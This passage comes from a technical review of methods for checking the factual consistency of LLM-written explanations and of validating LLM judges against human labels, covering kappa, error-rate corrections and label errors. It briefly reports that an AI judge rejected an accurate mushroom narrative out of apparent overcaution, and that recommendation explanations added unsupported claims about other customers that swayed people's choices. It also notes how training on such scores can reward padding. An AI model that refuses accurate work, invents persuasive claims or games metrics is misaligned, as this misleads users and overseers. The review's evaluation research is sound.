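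The entailment model's input doesn't include the evidence, and it includes the claim only if the explanation repeats it. The three-sentence drug explanation would probably fail, because it doesn't show that the claim was about halving heart attacks. "The evidence refutes the claim" would pass easily, though it explains nothing. An explanation full of invented facts could pass too. The measure can detect when an explanation contradicts its own verdict, but not when the verdict or the facts are wrong.

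#### Span coverage

Two further measures compare the phrase pairs that the explanation mentions, *S*ₑ, with the pairs that CLUE supplied, *S*ᵣ:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S_e \cap S_r|}{|S_r|} \qquad\qquad \text{extraneous} = \frac{|S_e \setminus S_r|}{|S_e|}$$

Suppose CLUE supplies three pairs for the drug claim, and one of them links "halves" to the counts of 50 and 40. If the explanation mentions that pair and one other not on the list, its coverage is 1/3 and its extraneous share is 1/2. "Extraneous" doesn't mean false, since the extra pair might be accurate and helpful. An explanation can also mention a listed pair but describe it wrongly.

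With the three main models, coverage was 0.08 to 0.44, so the explanations mentioned fewer than half of the pairs the model had been told to use. The extraneous share ranged from 0.20 to 0.83. Sun's thesis reports a further test with a model designed for step-by-step reasoning. That model's coverage was higher, at 0.58 and 0.67 for the two versions of CLUE, but its extraneous share was 0.59 to 0.64.

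#### Fit with the model's reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested reasoning faithfulness separately. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that affect the model's uncertainty most. With the three main models, the correlation between the two measures was slightly negative for the ordinary prompt (−0.13 to −0.03) and slightly positive for CLUE (0.005 to 0.102). CLUE did better, but even a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

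In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach by estimating how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer and, separately, to its explanation, then correlating the two rankings of words. Depending on the model and dataset, the average correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with one estimation method and 0.39 to 0.46 with another, so the score depends heavily on the method.

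The average scores of right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011 under the method with the lower correlations, and neither kind of answer consistently scored higher. A high score on this measure is therefore no evidence that the answer is right.

#### The human ranking of 120 explanations

Twelve people ranked explanations of 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of CLUE's two versions. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE's explanations came first about twice as often as the ordinary ones. But because CLUE had two of the three entries, random ranking would also have put it first about 67% of the time.

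| Criterion | CLUE ranked first |
|---|---|
| Lack of redundancy | 76% |
| Helpfulness | 73% |
| Coverage of important information | 72% |
| Consistency with the claim and evidence | 72% |
| Overall quality | 68% |

The result for overall quality is almost exactly at chance, and the others are only 5 to 9 points above it. The raters also rarely agreed. Sun's thesis reports their agreement as Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For overall quality, *W* was between 0.002 and 0.158.

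The ranking is therefore weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations. It also does not validate label-explanation entailment, because the raters judged whether an explanation was consistent with the claim and the evidence, while the automatic measure tests whether it fits the verdict.

### Explanations of recommendations

The source for checking a recommendation's explanation is usually a short list of facts about the item. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain recommendations of coffee and hotels to 529 people. Most of the explanations for the more sustainable items mentioned an environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or a hotel's Green Key certificate. They then used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the recorded attribute supported each environmental statement.

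The judge passed 99.2% of 790 explanations. The six that failed all overstated the attribute, for example by saying that "recyclable" packaging will be recycled. Two researchers rechecked 59 explanations and agreed with the judge on nearly all of them.

This is good evidence that the model rarely invented environmental attributes, but the check covered only those attributes. In one version of the experiment, the prompt told Claude to describe what similar customers had done, and one explanation began "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel". The catalogue fields that the team describes contain no booking or sales figures, so the model had no evidence for such statements.

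About 260 of the 790 explanations came from this version. If a judge counted their statements about other customers as unsupported, the share of fully supported explanations would drop from 99.2% to about two-thirds.

The unsupported statements about other customers, which the consistency check never examined, also affected people's choices. With them, 67% of participants chose a more sustainable item, compared with 54% when the explanation only named the environmental attribute. Describing the attribute's benefits without mentioning other customers worked about as well (69%).

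### Narratives about a model's predictions

When a narrative explains another model's prediction, the source is a technical explanation such as a list of SHAP values. The judge in Explingo scores *accuracy* as 1 if every value and direction in the narrative matches this list, and 0 otherwise. It scores *completeness* separately:

- 0 if the narrative leaves out a feature
- 1 if it mentions every feature but not all their values or directions
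- 2 if it includes everything

A narrative that mentions only one feature can be accurate but incomplete. Scoring accuracy and completeness separately addresses the main weakness of *FActScore*, which doesn't penalise omissions.

GPT-4o grades each narrative five times, and the system averages the results. Its grades matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives for each measure. That figure is probably optimistic, because Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the prompts on the same narratives until agreement reached at least 95%.

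The judge had trouble with narratives on new topics. One set about computer files used comparisons such as "the larger file size" and received an average accuracy of 0. The judge had the size of the file but no information about other files, so it couldn't verify that the file was larger. A person with the same information couldn't have verified it either, so the problem was missing evidence.

The judge also rejected an accurate narrative about a mushroom. The narrative said that the mushroom's lack of odour made the model more likely to predict that it was poisonous, which matched the SHAP values. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o overcautious about poisonous mushrooms. GPT-4o may also have compared the statement with its own knowledge of mushrooms instead of with the SHAP values. Its task was to check whether the narrative described the predictive model accurately,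 even if that model was wrong about mushrooms.

### What each design counts as an error

Two judges can both report a score called "factuality" while measuring different faults:

| Design | What lowers the score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap or embedding similarity | Different wording or a different topic | Swapped numbers |
| Entailment model | A sentence that the source does not entail | True facts chosen to mislead |
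| Questions and answers | A detail that differs from the source's answer | A false detail that no question covers |
| Claim splitting, average score | Each unsupported claim, all with equal weight | The importance of one false claim among many true ones |
| Claim splitting, strict score | Any unsupported claim | How many claims are unsupported |
| MiniCheck | A sentence that no single document supports | A second document that contradicts the sentence |
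| LLM judge | Whatever the written criterion names | Anything the criterion leaves out |
| Label-explanation entailment | An explanation that does not imply the verdict | False facts that favour the verdict |
| Span coverage | A supplied phrase pair that the explanation omits | A pair that the explanation describes wrongly |
| Comparison of word contributions | An answer and explanation that depend on different words | False facts |

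If a developer trains a model on the score, the choice also affects what the model learns to write. The average score rewards padding an explanation with safe facts, while the strict score rewards keeping it short. Label-explanation entailment rewards restating the verdict. For a fact-check like the drug example, a developer could combine a strict check against the trial report with a check that the explanation fits the verdict. The invented withdrawal would fail the check against the report, but a bare restatement of the verdict would pass both, so the developer would also need to measure completeness to catch it.

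## Studies comparing factual-consistency judges with human labels

A factual-consistency judge is designed to flag certain errors. Researchers measure how often it flags the right texts by running it on texts that people have also labelled and comparing the two sets of labels.

### How to validate a judge

For a developer who wants to check explanations like the one about the drug, a validation study has five steps:

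1. Write down the criterion before anyone labels anything. The instructions must settle whether an explanation fails for any claim missing from the trial report or only for a false one, and whether a figure that follows by arithmetic counts as supported.
2. Sample texts like those the judge will check in use, with the same topics and lengths and from the same models.
3. Have people label the texts without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence them.
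4. Have at least two people label some of the same texts independently, and calculate their kappa. If people agree only weakly, a low score for the judge may mean that the criterion is unclear.
5. Report the judge's kappa, its false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, each with an interval.

The precision of a judge's estimated false-negative rate is often limited more by the number of faulty explanations than by the total sample size. If people label 100 explanations and find 10 faulty, and the judge misses 2 of those 10, its estimated false-negative rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 51%.

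### Seven judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues followed most of these steps in October 2026. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 (interval 0.73 to 0.88). The team calculated the interval by resampling whole questions rather than single answers, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. The annotators agreed less on TruthfulQA (0.69) than on HotpotQA (0.83).

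The team then gave seven LLM judges the same answers with different prompts. One prompt described consistency as the criterion, and another described correctness. The correctness prompt also stated that an answer does not contradict the reference merely by including information the reference lacks.

For GPT-5.4 and the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, of which the annotator had labelled 134 as faulty, the counts were:

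| | Consistency prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 133 | 121 |
| Faulty answers passed (false negatives) | 1 | 13 |
| Sound answers flagged (false positives) | 110 | 20 |
| Sound answers passed | 56 | 146 |

With the consistency prompt, the judge and the annotator agreed on 133 + 56 = 189 answers, so *p*ₒ = 0.630. The judge flagged 243 answers (81%) and the annotator 134 (44.7%). By chance they would both flag an answer 0.81 × 0.447 of the time and both pass one 0.19 × 0.553 of the time, which gives *p*ₑ = 0.467. Kappa is then:

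$$\kappa = \frac{0.630 - 0.467}{1 - 0.467} = 0.31$$

With the correctness prompt, they agreed on 267 answers, so *p*ₒ = 0.890. Chance agreement was 0.503, and kappa rose to 0.78. A simple approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.20 to 0.41 for the consistency prompt and 0.71 to 0.85 for the correctness prompt, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

The false-positive rate fell from 66% (110 of 166) to 12% (20 of 166), while the false-negative rate rose from 1% to 10%. The false-negative rate may have risen partly because the task was harder. The correctness prompt supplies no evidence about details that the reference doesn't cover, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to decide whether they are true.

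The other judges varied in how much they gained. Each range below covers the answers of the three models:

| Judge | Kappa, consistency prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
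| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

Even the best judges usually agreed with the annotator less than the second annotator did. The smallest judges were also unpredictable. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B passed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 faulty answers. Yet all seven judges had correctly labelled six simple test cases, including a right answer with a true detail added. A judge that labels a few simple examples correctly may therefore still fail on realistic text.

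### The criterion and the length of the prompt

The correctness prompt was also longer than the consistency prompt and included a decision tree, so its extra structure could have caused the improvement. To separate the two explanations, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the consistency prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four:

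| Criterion | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the judge's criterion from consistency to correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and 0.43 with structured ones. Adding structure to the correctness prompt made hardly any difference, but adding it to the consistency prompt lowered kappa because false positives rose from 266 to 317. The extra instructions probably made the judge apply the consistency criterion more strictly, so it agreed less with the annotators, who were labelling for correctness.

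The team also tested whether true additions caused the false positives. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without rewording it. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened answers, which left 138 pairs. GPT-5-mini with the consistency prompt flagged 53% of the original answers but only 23% of the shortened ones. The deletions turned 45 false positives into correct verdicts and created 4 new false positives.

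The judge stopped flagging some answers once the additions were deleted. One of these was about the city on the River Yarra. The reference was "Melbourne", and the model had added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. But additions can't be the only cause of the false positives, since the judge still flagged 32 correct answers after the deletion.

#### Claude Opus 4.7

Changing the prompt barely affected Claude Opus 4.7. It flagged 27 of the 166 sound Llama answers with the consistency prompt and 17 with the correctness prompt. GPT-5.4 flagged 110 with the consistency prompt. Opus had less room to improve because it already accepted most true additions. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify why the models differed, and they warn against using the difference to rank them.

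It may even indicate a weakness in Claude Opus 4.7 as a consistency judge. Under the consistency prompt, judges had to flag unsupported claims and could not use outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4 may have followed these instructions more literally. The team didn't collect the human consistency labels needed to check this.

### Word overlap and strict entailment

Valjakka and colleagues compared two older metrics, word overlap and embedding similarity, with the same labels. These metrics produce scores, so the team had to choose a cut-off below which an answer counted as faulty. They chose it using two-thirds of the answers and tested it on the remaining third, repeating the process so that each third was used once for testing.

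| Method | Kappa | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.35 to 0.47 | Passes faulty answers |
| BERTScore (embedding similarity) | 0.32 to 0.49 | Varies with the answering model |
| Entailment model, usual cut-off | 0.03 to 0.05 | Flags sound answers |
| Entailment model, best cut-off in hindsight | 0.22 to 0.40 | Varies with the answering model |

The entailment model treated the short reference as the premise and the whole answer as the hypothesis. "Melbourne" alone does not entail that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne or that the city is the capital of Victoria. The model therefore flagged 155 of the 166 sound Llama answers and all but one of the faulty ones. Flagging nearly every answer gives a kappa close to 0, as does passing every answer.

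Agreement was still modest after the team lowered the cut-off to the best value, an entailment probability of 0.01, which was the lowest nonzero setting they tried. This result provides little evidence about entailment models that receive a full document as the premise, which is how most factual-consistency judges use them.

### From short answers to explanations

Valjakka and colleagues limit their conclusions to English questions with short reference answers. An explanation usually comes with a much fuller source, such as the trial report, so consistency is often the right criterion and GPT-5.4's strict reading might be an advantage. The size of the gain from the correctness prompt therefore won't carry over to explanations, but evaluators should still need to specify the criterion, because the judges applied an identical prompt so differently.

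Judges may agree with human labels less often on explanations than on short answers, because explanations tend to be longer. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (about two dozen words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. One likely reason is that longer texts contain more claims, and under a strict label a judge's mistake about one claim can change the label for the whole text.

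Another 258 answers hit a length limit and ended mid-sentence. On these, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.56, compared with 0.79 on complete answers. The second annotator's agreement fell less, from 0.83 to 0.75, so ambiguous texts don't fully explain the judges' difficulty.

Faults were also common in this study, at 38% to 51% of each model's answers. A good explanation generator might produce far fewer, and kappa depends on how common they are. Suppose GPT-5.4 kept the error rates it had on the Llama answers with the correctness prompt, but only 5% of texts were faulty. It would flag 16% of the texts, and only 28% of those would be faulty. Its kappa would fall from 0.78 to 0.38 even though the judge had not changed. A developer deciding whether to use a judge on another kind of text should therefore look at its two error rates rather than its kappa.

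### Validations inside other papers

Many papers use an LLM judge to produce labels for another purpose and validate the judge in the process. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-70B to decide whether the document a model cites supports the sentence. This is a consistency criterion, and it is closer to checking an explanation because the model was writing long reports from up to 15 documents. The study then used the judge's labels to train and test a detector that uses the writing model's internal signals.

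Two people assessed 100 randomly sampled judgements, 50 for each of two writing models. The judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.71 between the two people. The judge's kappa was 0.71 for the smaller writing model and 0.64 for the larger one.

The sample is small for such a close comparison. If about a quarter of the citations were faulty, the interval around 0.68 would be roughly 0.5 to 0.85. By the judge's labels, 19% of the larger model's citations were faulty, so a sample of 50 would contain only nine or ten faulty ones. The overall agreement is encouraging, but the sample is too small to estimate the false-negative rate precisely. Dassen and colleagues found that the judge's labels varied by less than 1.5% when they changed its randomness setting, so the labels were stable, though not necessarily correct.

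Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained a similar detector for wrong answers, with labels from GPT-5 mini. Labelling their own models' answers by hand was not feasible, so they validated the judge on TruthfulQA, which comes with human labels:

| | People: incorrect | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| Judge: correct | 4 | 897 |

The judge agreed with people on 95.3% of these 1,853 samples (kappa 0.91). It marked only 0.5% of the incorrect answers as correct, but it marked 8.5% of the correct answers as incorrect, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A detector trained on such labels could learn to treat hedging as a sign of error.

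The 95.3% agreement excludes some of the difficult cases. Fujikawa and Sato began with 2,000 samples, had the judge recheck every answer it had labelled incorrect, and discarded 147 whose second verdict contradicted the first. If they had counted the first verdicts on those 147, agreement would have been between 88.3% and 95.7%, depending on how many of those verdicts were right. The same filter removed between 3% and 25% of the answers in the datasets they actually studied, so the 95.3% applies only to answers on which the judge was consistent.

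### Correcting a judge's average

Developers often need an overall rate, such as the share of a model's explanations that are faulty, rather than a verdict on each text. If they know the judge's error rates, they can use them to adjust the share of explanations it flags.

The correction uses two standard terms from medical testing. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty texts that the judge flags, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. *Specificity* is the share of sound texts that it passes, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the two ways in which a text can be flagged. If *θ* is the true rate of faulty texts and *p* is the rate at which the judge flags texts:

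$$p = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose GPT-5.4 with the consistency prompt flags 75% of a new batch of answers. Its sensitivity on the Llama answers was 133/134 = 0.993 and its specificity was 56/166 = 0.337. The estimated true rate is:

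$$\theta = \frac{0.75 + 0.337 - 1}{0.993 + 0.337 - 1} = \frac{0.087}{0.330} \approx 0.26$$

The judge flagged 75% of the answers, but only about a quarter of all the answers are likely to be faulty. It would flag 66% of a batch with no faulty answers, so most of its flags are false positives.

A judge's average can also be nearly right by luck. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 47.0% of the Llama answers and the annotator flagged 44.7%, because the judge's 20 false positives and 13 false negatives almost cancelled out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With these error rates, the judge overstates the rate of faulty answers when the true rate is below about 55% and understates it above that.

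#### Instability with a small denominator

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is usually called Youden's *J*. It measures how much more often the judge flags faulty texts than sound ones, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *J* is small.

With the consistency prompt, *J* is 0.33. The flagged rate can only range from 66% (no faulty answers) to 99% (all faulty), so each percentage point in that rate moves the estimated share of faulty answers by three points. The estimate is just as sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. If the judge had wrongly flagged six more of the 166 sound answers, the estimate for the new batch would drop from 26% to 17%. With the correctness prompt, where *J* is 0.78, six more errors would lower an estimate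 of 26% to 23%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. In its simplest form, with *n* texts in the new batch and *m*₁ faulty and *m*₀ sound texts in the labelled sample, the variance is:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

For a new batch of 1,000 answers, the 95% interval around the 26% is about 8% to 44% with the consistency prompt and would be about 20% to 33% with the correctness prompt.

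With the consistency prompt, 79% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so labelling more sound answers would help more than running the judge on more answers, which would make little difference. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten texts of each kind, then choosing how many more of each to label. A developer can't always control the mix, though, because people find out which texts are sound only by labelling them.

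#### Error rates that don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new batch as on the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On the labelled sample, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It then labelled 65,704 pairs. The sample contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper assumes that the error rates also hold for those pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

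Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on different models' answers can lead to large errors, as Valjakka and colleagues' counts show. With the consistency prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, or 99%. A researcher who corrected this figure with the error rates from the Llama answers would estimate that 99% were faulty, but the annotator found only 51%. The correction fails because the judge flagged 98% of Mistral's sound answers, compared with 66% of Llama's.

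The correctness prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. The judge flagged 59% of the Mistral answers, and correcting that estimate with Llama's error rates would raise it only to 60%.

Lee and colleagues show that the estimator, unlike some alternatives, stays unbiased when faults are more or less common in the new batch than in the labelled sample. This does not hold if the judge errs more often on the new texts. A developer who changes the model that writes the explanations should therefore label at least a few of the new model's texts.

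### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the small denominator. People label a random sample from the new batch itself, and the judge labels the whole batch. A later version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the rate of faulty texts that people found in the sample, and the two *p̂* terms are the rates at which the judge flagged texts in the batch and in the sample. If the judge flags a larger share of the batch than of the sample, the sample probably contained too few faulty texts, so the formula raises the human estimate. The weight *λ* depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels. If the judge is useless, *λ* is close to 0 and the estimate is the human average.

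The method requires the labelled sample to represent the batch, but it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same on other data. Suppose a developer ignored this requirement and used the 300 Llama answers as the sample for the new batch, of which GPT-5.4 flagged 75%. The annotator found 44.7% of the Llama answers faulty and the judge flagged 81%, so the estimate would be 44.7% + *λ*(75% − 81%). That is between 39% and 45% for any *λ* from 0 to 1, well above the 26% from the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of answers, 26% is the better estimate, because faults are less common in the new batch than in the sample.

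*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that researchers can in principle reuse Rogan–Gladen error rates for many models, but that PPI++ requires new human labels for each model they evaluate.

Those new labels improve precision. The table applies the standard variance formulas to a batch of 1,000 answers with a true rate of 26%, and uses GPT-5.4's error rates on the Llama answers:

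| Method | New human labels | 95% margin, consistency prompt | 95% margin, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, reusing the 300 Llama labels | 0 | ±18 points | ±6 points |
| Human labels alone | 300 | ±5 points | ±5 points |
| PPI++ | 300 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

The judge with the consistency prompt adds almost nothing to 300 new human labels, and even the better judge narrows the margin of error by only about a percentage point. The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it needs no further human labelling once the error rates are known, which helps developers who evaluate dozens of versions of a model. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so neither can fix annotators' mistakes.

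### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators, which a kappa of 0.78 alone cannot establish. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does about as well as the omitted annotator in at least half of these comparisons. The researcher can also allow the model to do slightly worse because it costs less.

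*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* applied its test to ten datasets, using six models and four prompting methods. Models could replace human annotators in some cases but not others, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. These models are now old, but the test works with any model.

The test needs several annotators, and it suits studies in which the same people label every text. Many projects instead divide the texts among a changing group of annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such data in four steps:

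1. Resample the texts at random, as in an ordinary bootstrap.
2. Draw a fixed number of human labels for each text to form an all-human panel.
3. Replace one of each text's human labels with the model's label to form a mixed panel.
4. Repeat this many times, and check whether agreement within the mixed panel is lower than within the all-human panel by more than a small margin.

About 100 texts were often sufficient. On real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passed for news summaries may fail for explanations of medical claims.

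The result also depends on the margin. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, the two people agreed at 0.81, while GPT-5.4 with the correctness prompt agreed with the main annotator at 0.78 on the Llama answers and 0.62 on the Mistral ones. With a margin of 0.05, the judge would probably be acceptable for the Llama answers if the sample were large enough, but not for the Mistral ones.

A judge passes either version of the test by agreeing with the annotators, whatever criterion they used. If the annotators had labelled for consistency, GPT-5.4 might have passed with the consistency prompt and failed with the correctness prompt. A judge could also match people as well as another person does and still flag too many sound explanations for its errors to cancel out. A developer who needs the overall rate of faulty explanations would therefore have to correct the judge's average.

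## Errors and disagreement in the human labels

A judge's kappa and error rates are only as accurate as the human labels used to compute them. Suppose 20 of 100 explanations are faulty, but the human annotators notice only 15 of them. A perfect judge would flag all 20, so 5 of its flags would count as false positives and its kappa would be 0.83. A judge that missed the same 5 as the annotators would get a kappa of 1.

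Human labels can be wrong, or differ from one another, for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason:

| Reason | Example from the drug explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | An annotator skims the text and overlooks the withdrawal | Label each sentence separately and recheck disputed labels |
| Lack of knowledge | An annotator can't tell whether a drop from 50 to 40 is a 20% fall | Use experts, or give annotators the evidence they need |
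| Legitimate disagreement | Careful annotators differ on whether the trial supports "The drug prevents one heart attack in five" | Clarify the criterion, or keep the full spread of ratings |

A majority vote removes scattered slips, but it doesn't help when most annotators lack the same knowledge, and it hides legitimate disagreement.

### Averaging bias

Benchmarks for factual consistency usually assume that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. But most provide only one overall label per summary, which doesn't show whether the annotators applied this strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this with five open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model labelled every sentence of a summary as supported (1) or unsupported (0). The team then calculated both the minimum of these labels, which is the strict rule, and their average.

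The table gives the correlation of each score with the overall human label for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, and the number of judges for which the average did better:

| Benchmark | Minimum | Average | Judges favouring the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

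If annotators followed the strict rule and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match the human labels perfectly and the average would not. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that annotators tend to pass summaries that are mostly right, which they call *averaging bias*.

#### The condition on judge error

The obvious objection is that the scores come from language models, which make mistakes. These mistakes affect the minimum more than the average, because a single false flag fails a sound summary under the strict rule. An error-prone model could therefore make the average look better even if every annotator had followed the strict rule.

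In reply, the team calculated how often a judge could mislabel a sentence before this would happen. The limit was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, the minimum should stay ahead at any error rate below 50%. The team then labelled 492 sentences by hand, without seeing the judges' labels, and estimated error rates of 10% to 29%, each below the limit for its benchmark.

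This reply is only partly convincing. According to the paper's text, the confidence intervals also fall below the limits, but its table gives upper ends of 22% to 26% on AggreFact-CNN, where the limit is 17.5%. The calculation also assumes that a judge flags sound sentences as often as it passes faulty ones, but many judges make one of these errors much more often than the other.

The two benchmarks with unanimous results also have problems. HaluEval labels the original reference summaries "faithful" and versions with hallucinations "unfaithful", so its labels reflect how the texts were made rather than an annotator's overall impression. In AggreFact-Other, the team set aside 54% of the sampled sentences as unclear or as fragments. For two judges on that benchmark, a rule that passes a text if any sentence is supported matched the labels better than the average did. Annotators are unlikely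 to use such a rule, so the judges were probably flagging too many sentences.

#### The audit of flagged sentences

Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors directly. They took summaries that were labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had flagged a sentence, and checked the flagged sentences against the source.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries with such a sentence | Checked sentences that were real errors |
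|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The samples are small, and the paper's authors did the reviewing. The labelling page hid the judges' verdicts, but only flagged sentences needed a label, so the reviewers could infer which ones the judges had flagged. Still, an error is easy to confirm once someone points it out, and the audit is better evidence of faulty labels than the correlations are.

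Labels can roughly follow the share of faulty sentences even if annotators don't average over sentences. An annotator might try to apply the strict rule, under which any faulty sentence fails the summary, but overlook each faulty sentence 40% of the time. This annotator would pass 40% of summaries with one faulty sentence, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three. Whether annotators average or overlook errors, a benchmark with such labels penalises a strict judge for finding real errors.

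#### Labelling each sentence

Labelling each sentence separately addresses both possible causes, because annotators have to judge the withdrawal on its own and can't let two good sentences outweigh it. But a single sentence can also be mostly right. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two datasets with human labels for each sentence, this time splitting the sentences into claims. For every judge on both datasets, the average of the claim labels again matched the human label better than the minimum did.

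Human annotators passed one sentence stating that a resolution had unanimous support, although the source reported only that "the ayes have it". But the team also reviewed 20 sentences that annotators had passed and in which all five judges had flagged a claim, and confirmed an error in only 9. Judging smaller units exposes more errors but also produces more false alarms, so someone has to check the flags.

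### Model labels first, human adjudication second

Relabelling a whole benchmark is expensive, so Atasoy and colleagues rechecked only disputed labels. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 235 summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. When the two models and the original human label did not all agree, two adjudicators judged the summary independently. They could see the original label, each model's reason and the passage each model flagged.

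The adjudicators overturned 22 of the 41 disputed labels in QAGS-C, or about 9% of the whole dataset. In SummEval, they overturned 78 of the 100 they reviewed, out of 242 disputed labels. The models' accuracy rose in every case:

| Judge and dataset | Original labels | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
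| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

The new SummEval figures are estimates that assume the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the reviewed ones. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's counts, which would give about 95% and 97% under that assumption. The QAGS-C figures match the counts.

Higher accuracy is weak evidence that the new labels are better, because adjudicators recheck a label only if at least one model disagrees with it. If they had tossed a coin for each of the 41 disputed QAGS-C labels, each model would have been right on about half of them, and its accuracy would have averaged about 91.3%. GPT-5 Mini's actual accuracy was lower than that, but Gemini's was well above it at 96.2%, so the adjudicators clearly sided with Gemini more often than chance would predict. This may be because Gemini was right or because its reasons were persuasive.

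Errors that the models share with the original annotators also go undetected, since nobody rechecked the unanimous labels. When the adjudicators could not settle a case by discussion, they used a majority vote of five labels, two of which came from the models.

### The risk of anchoring

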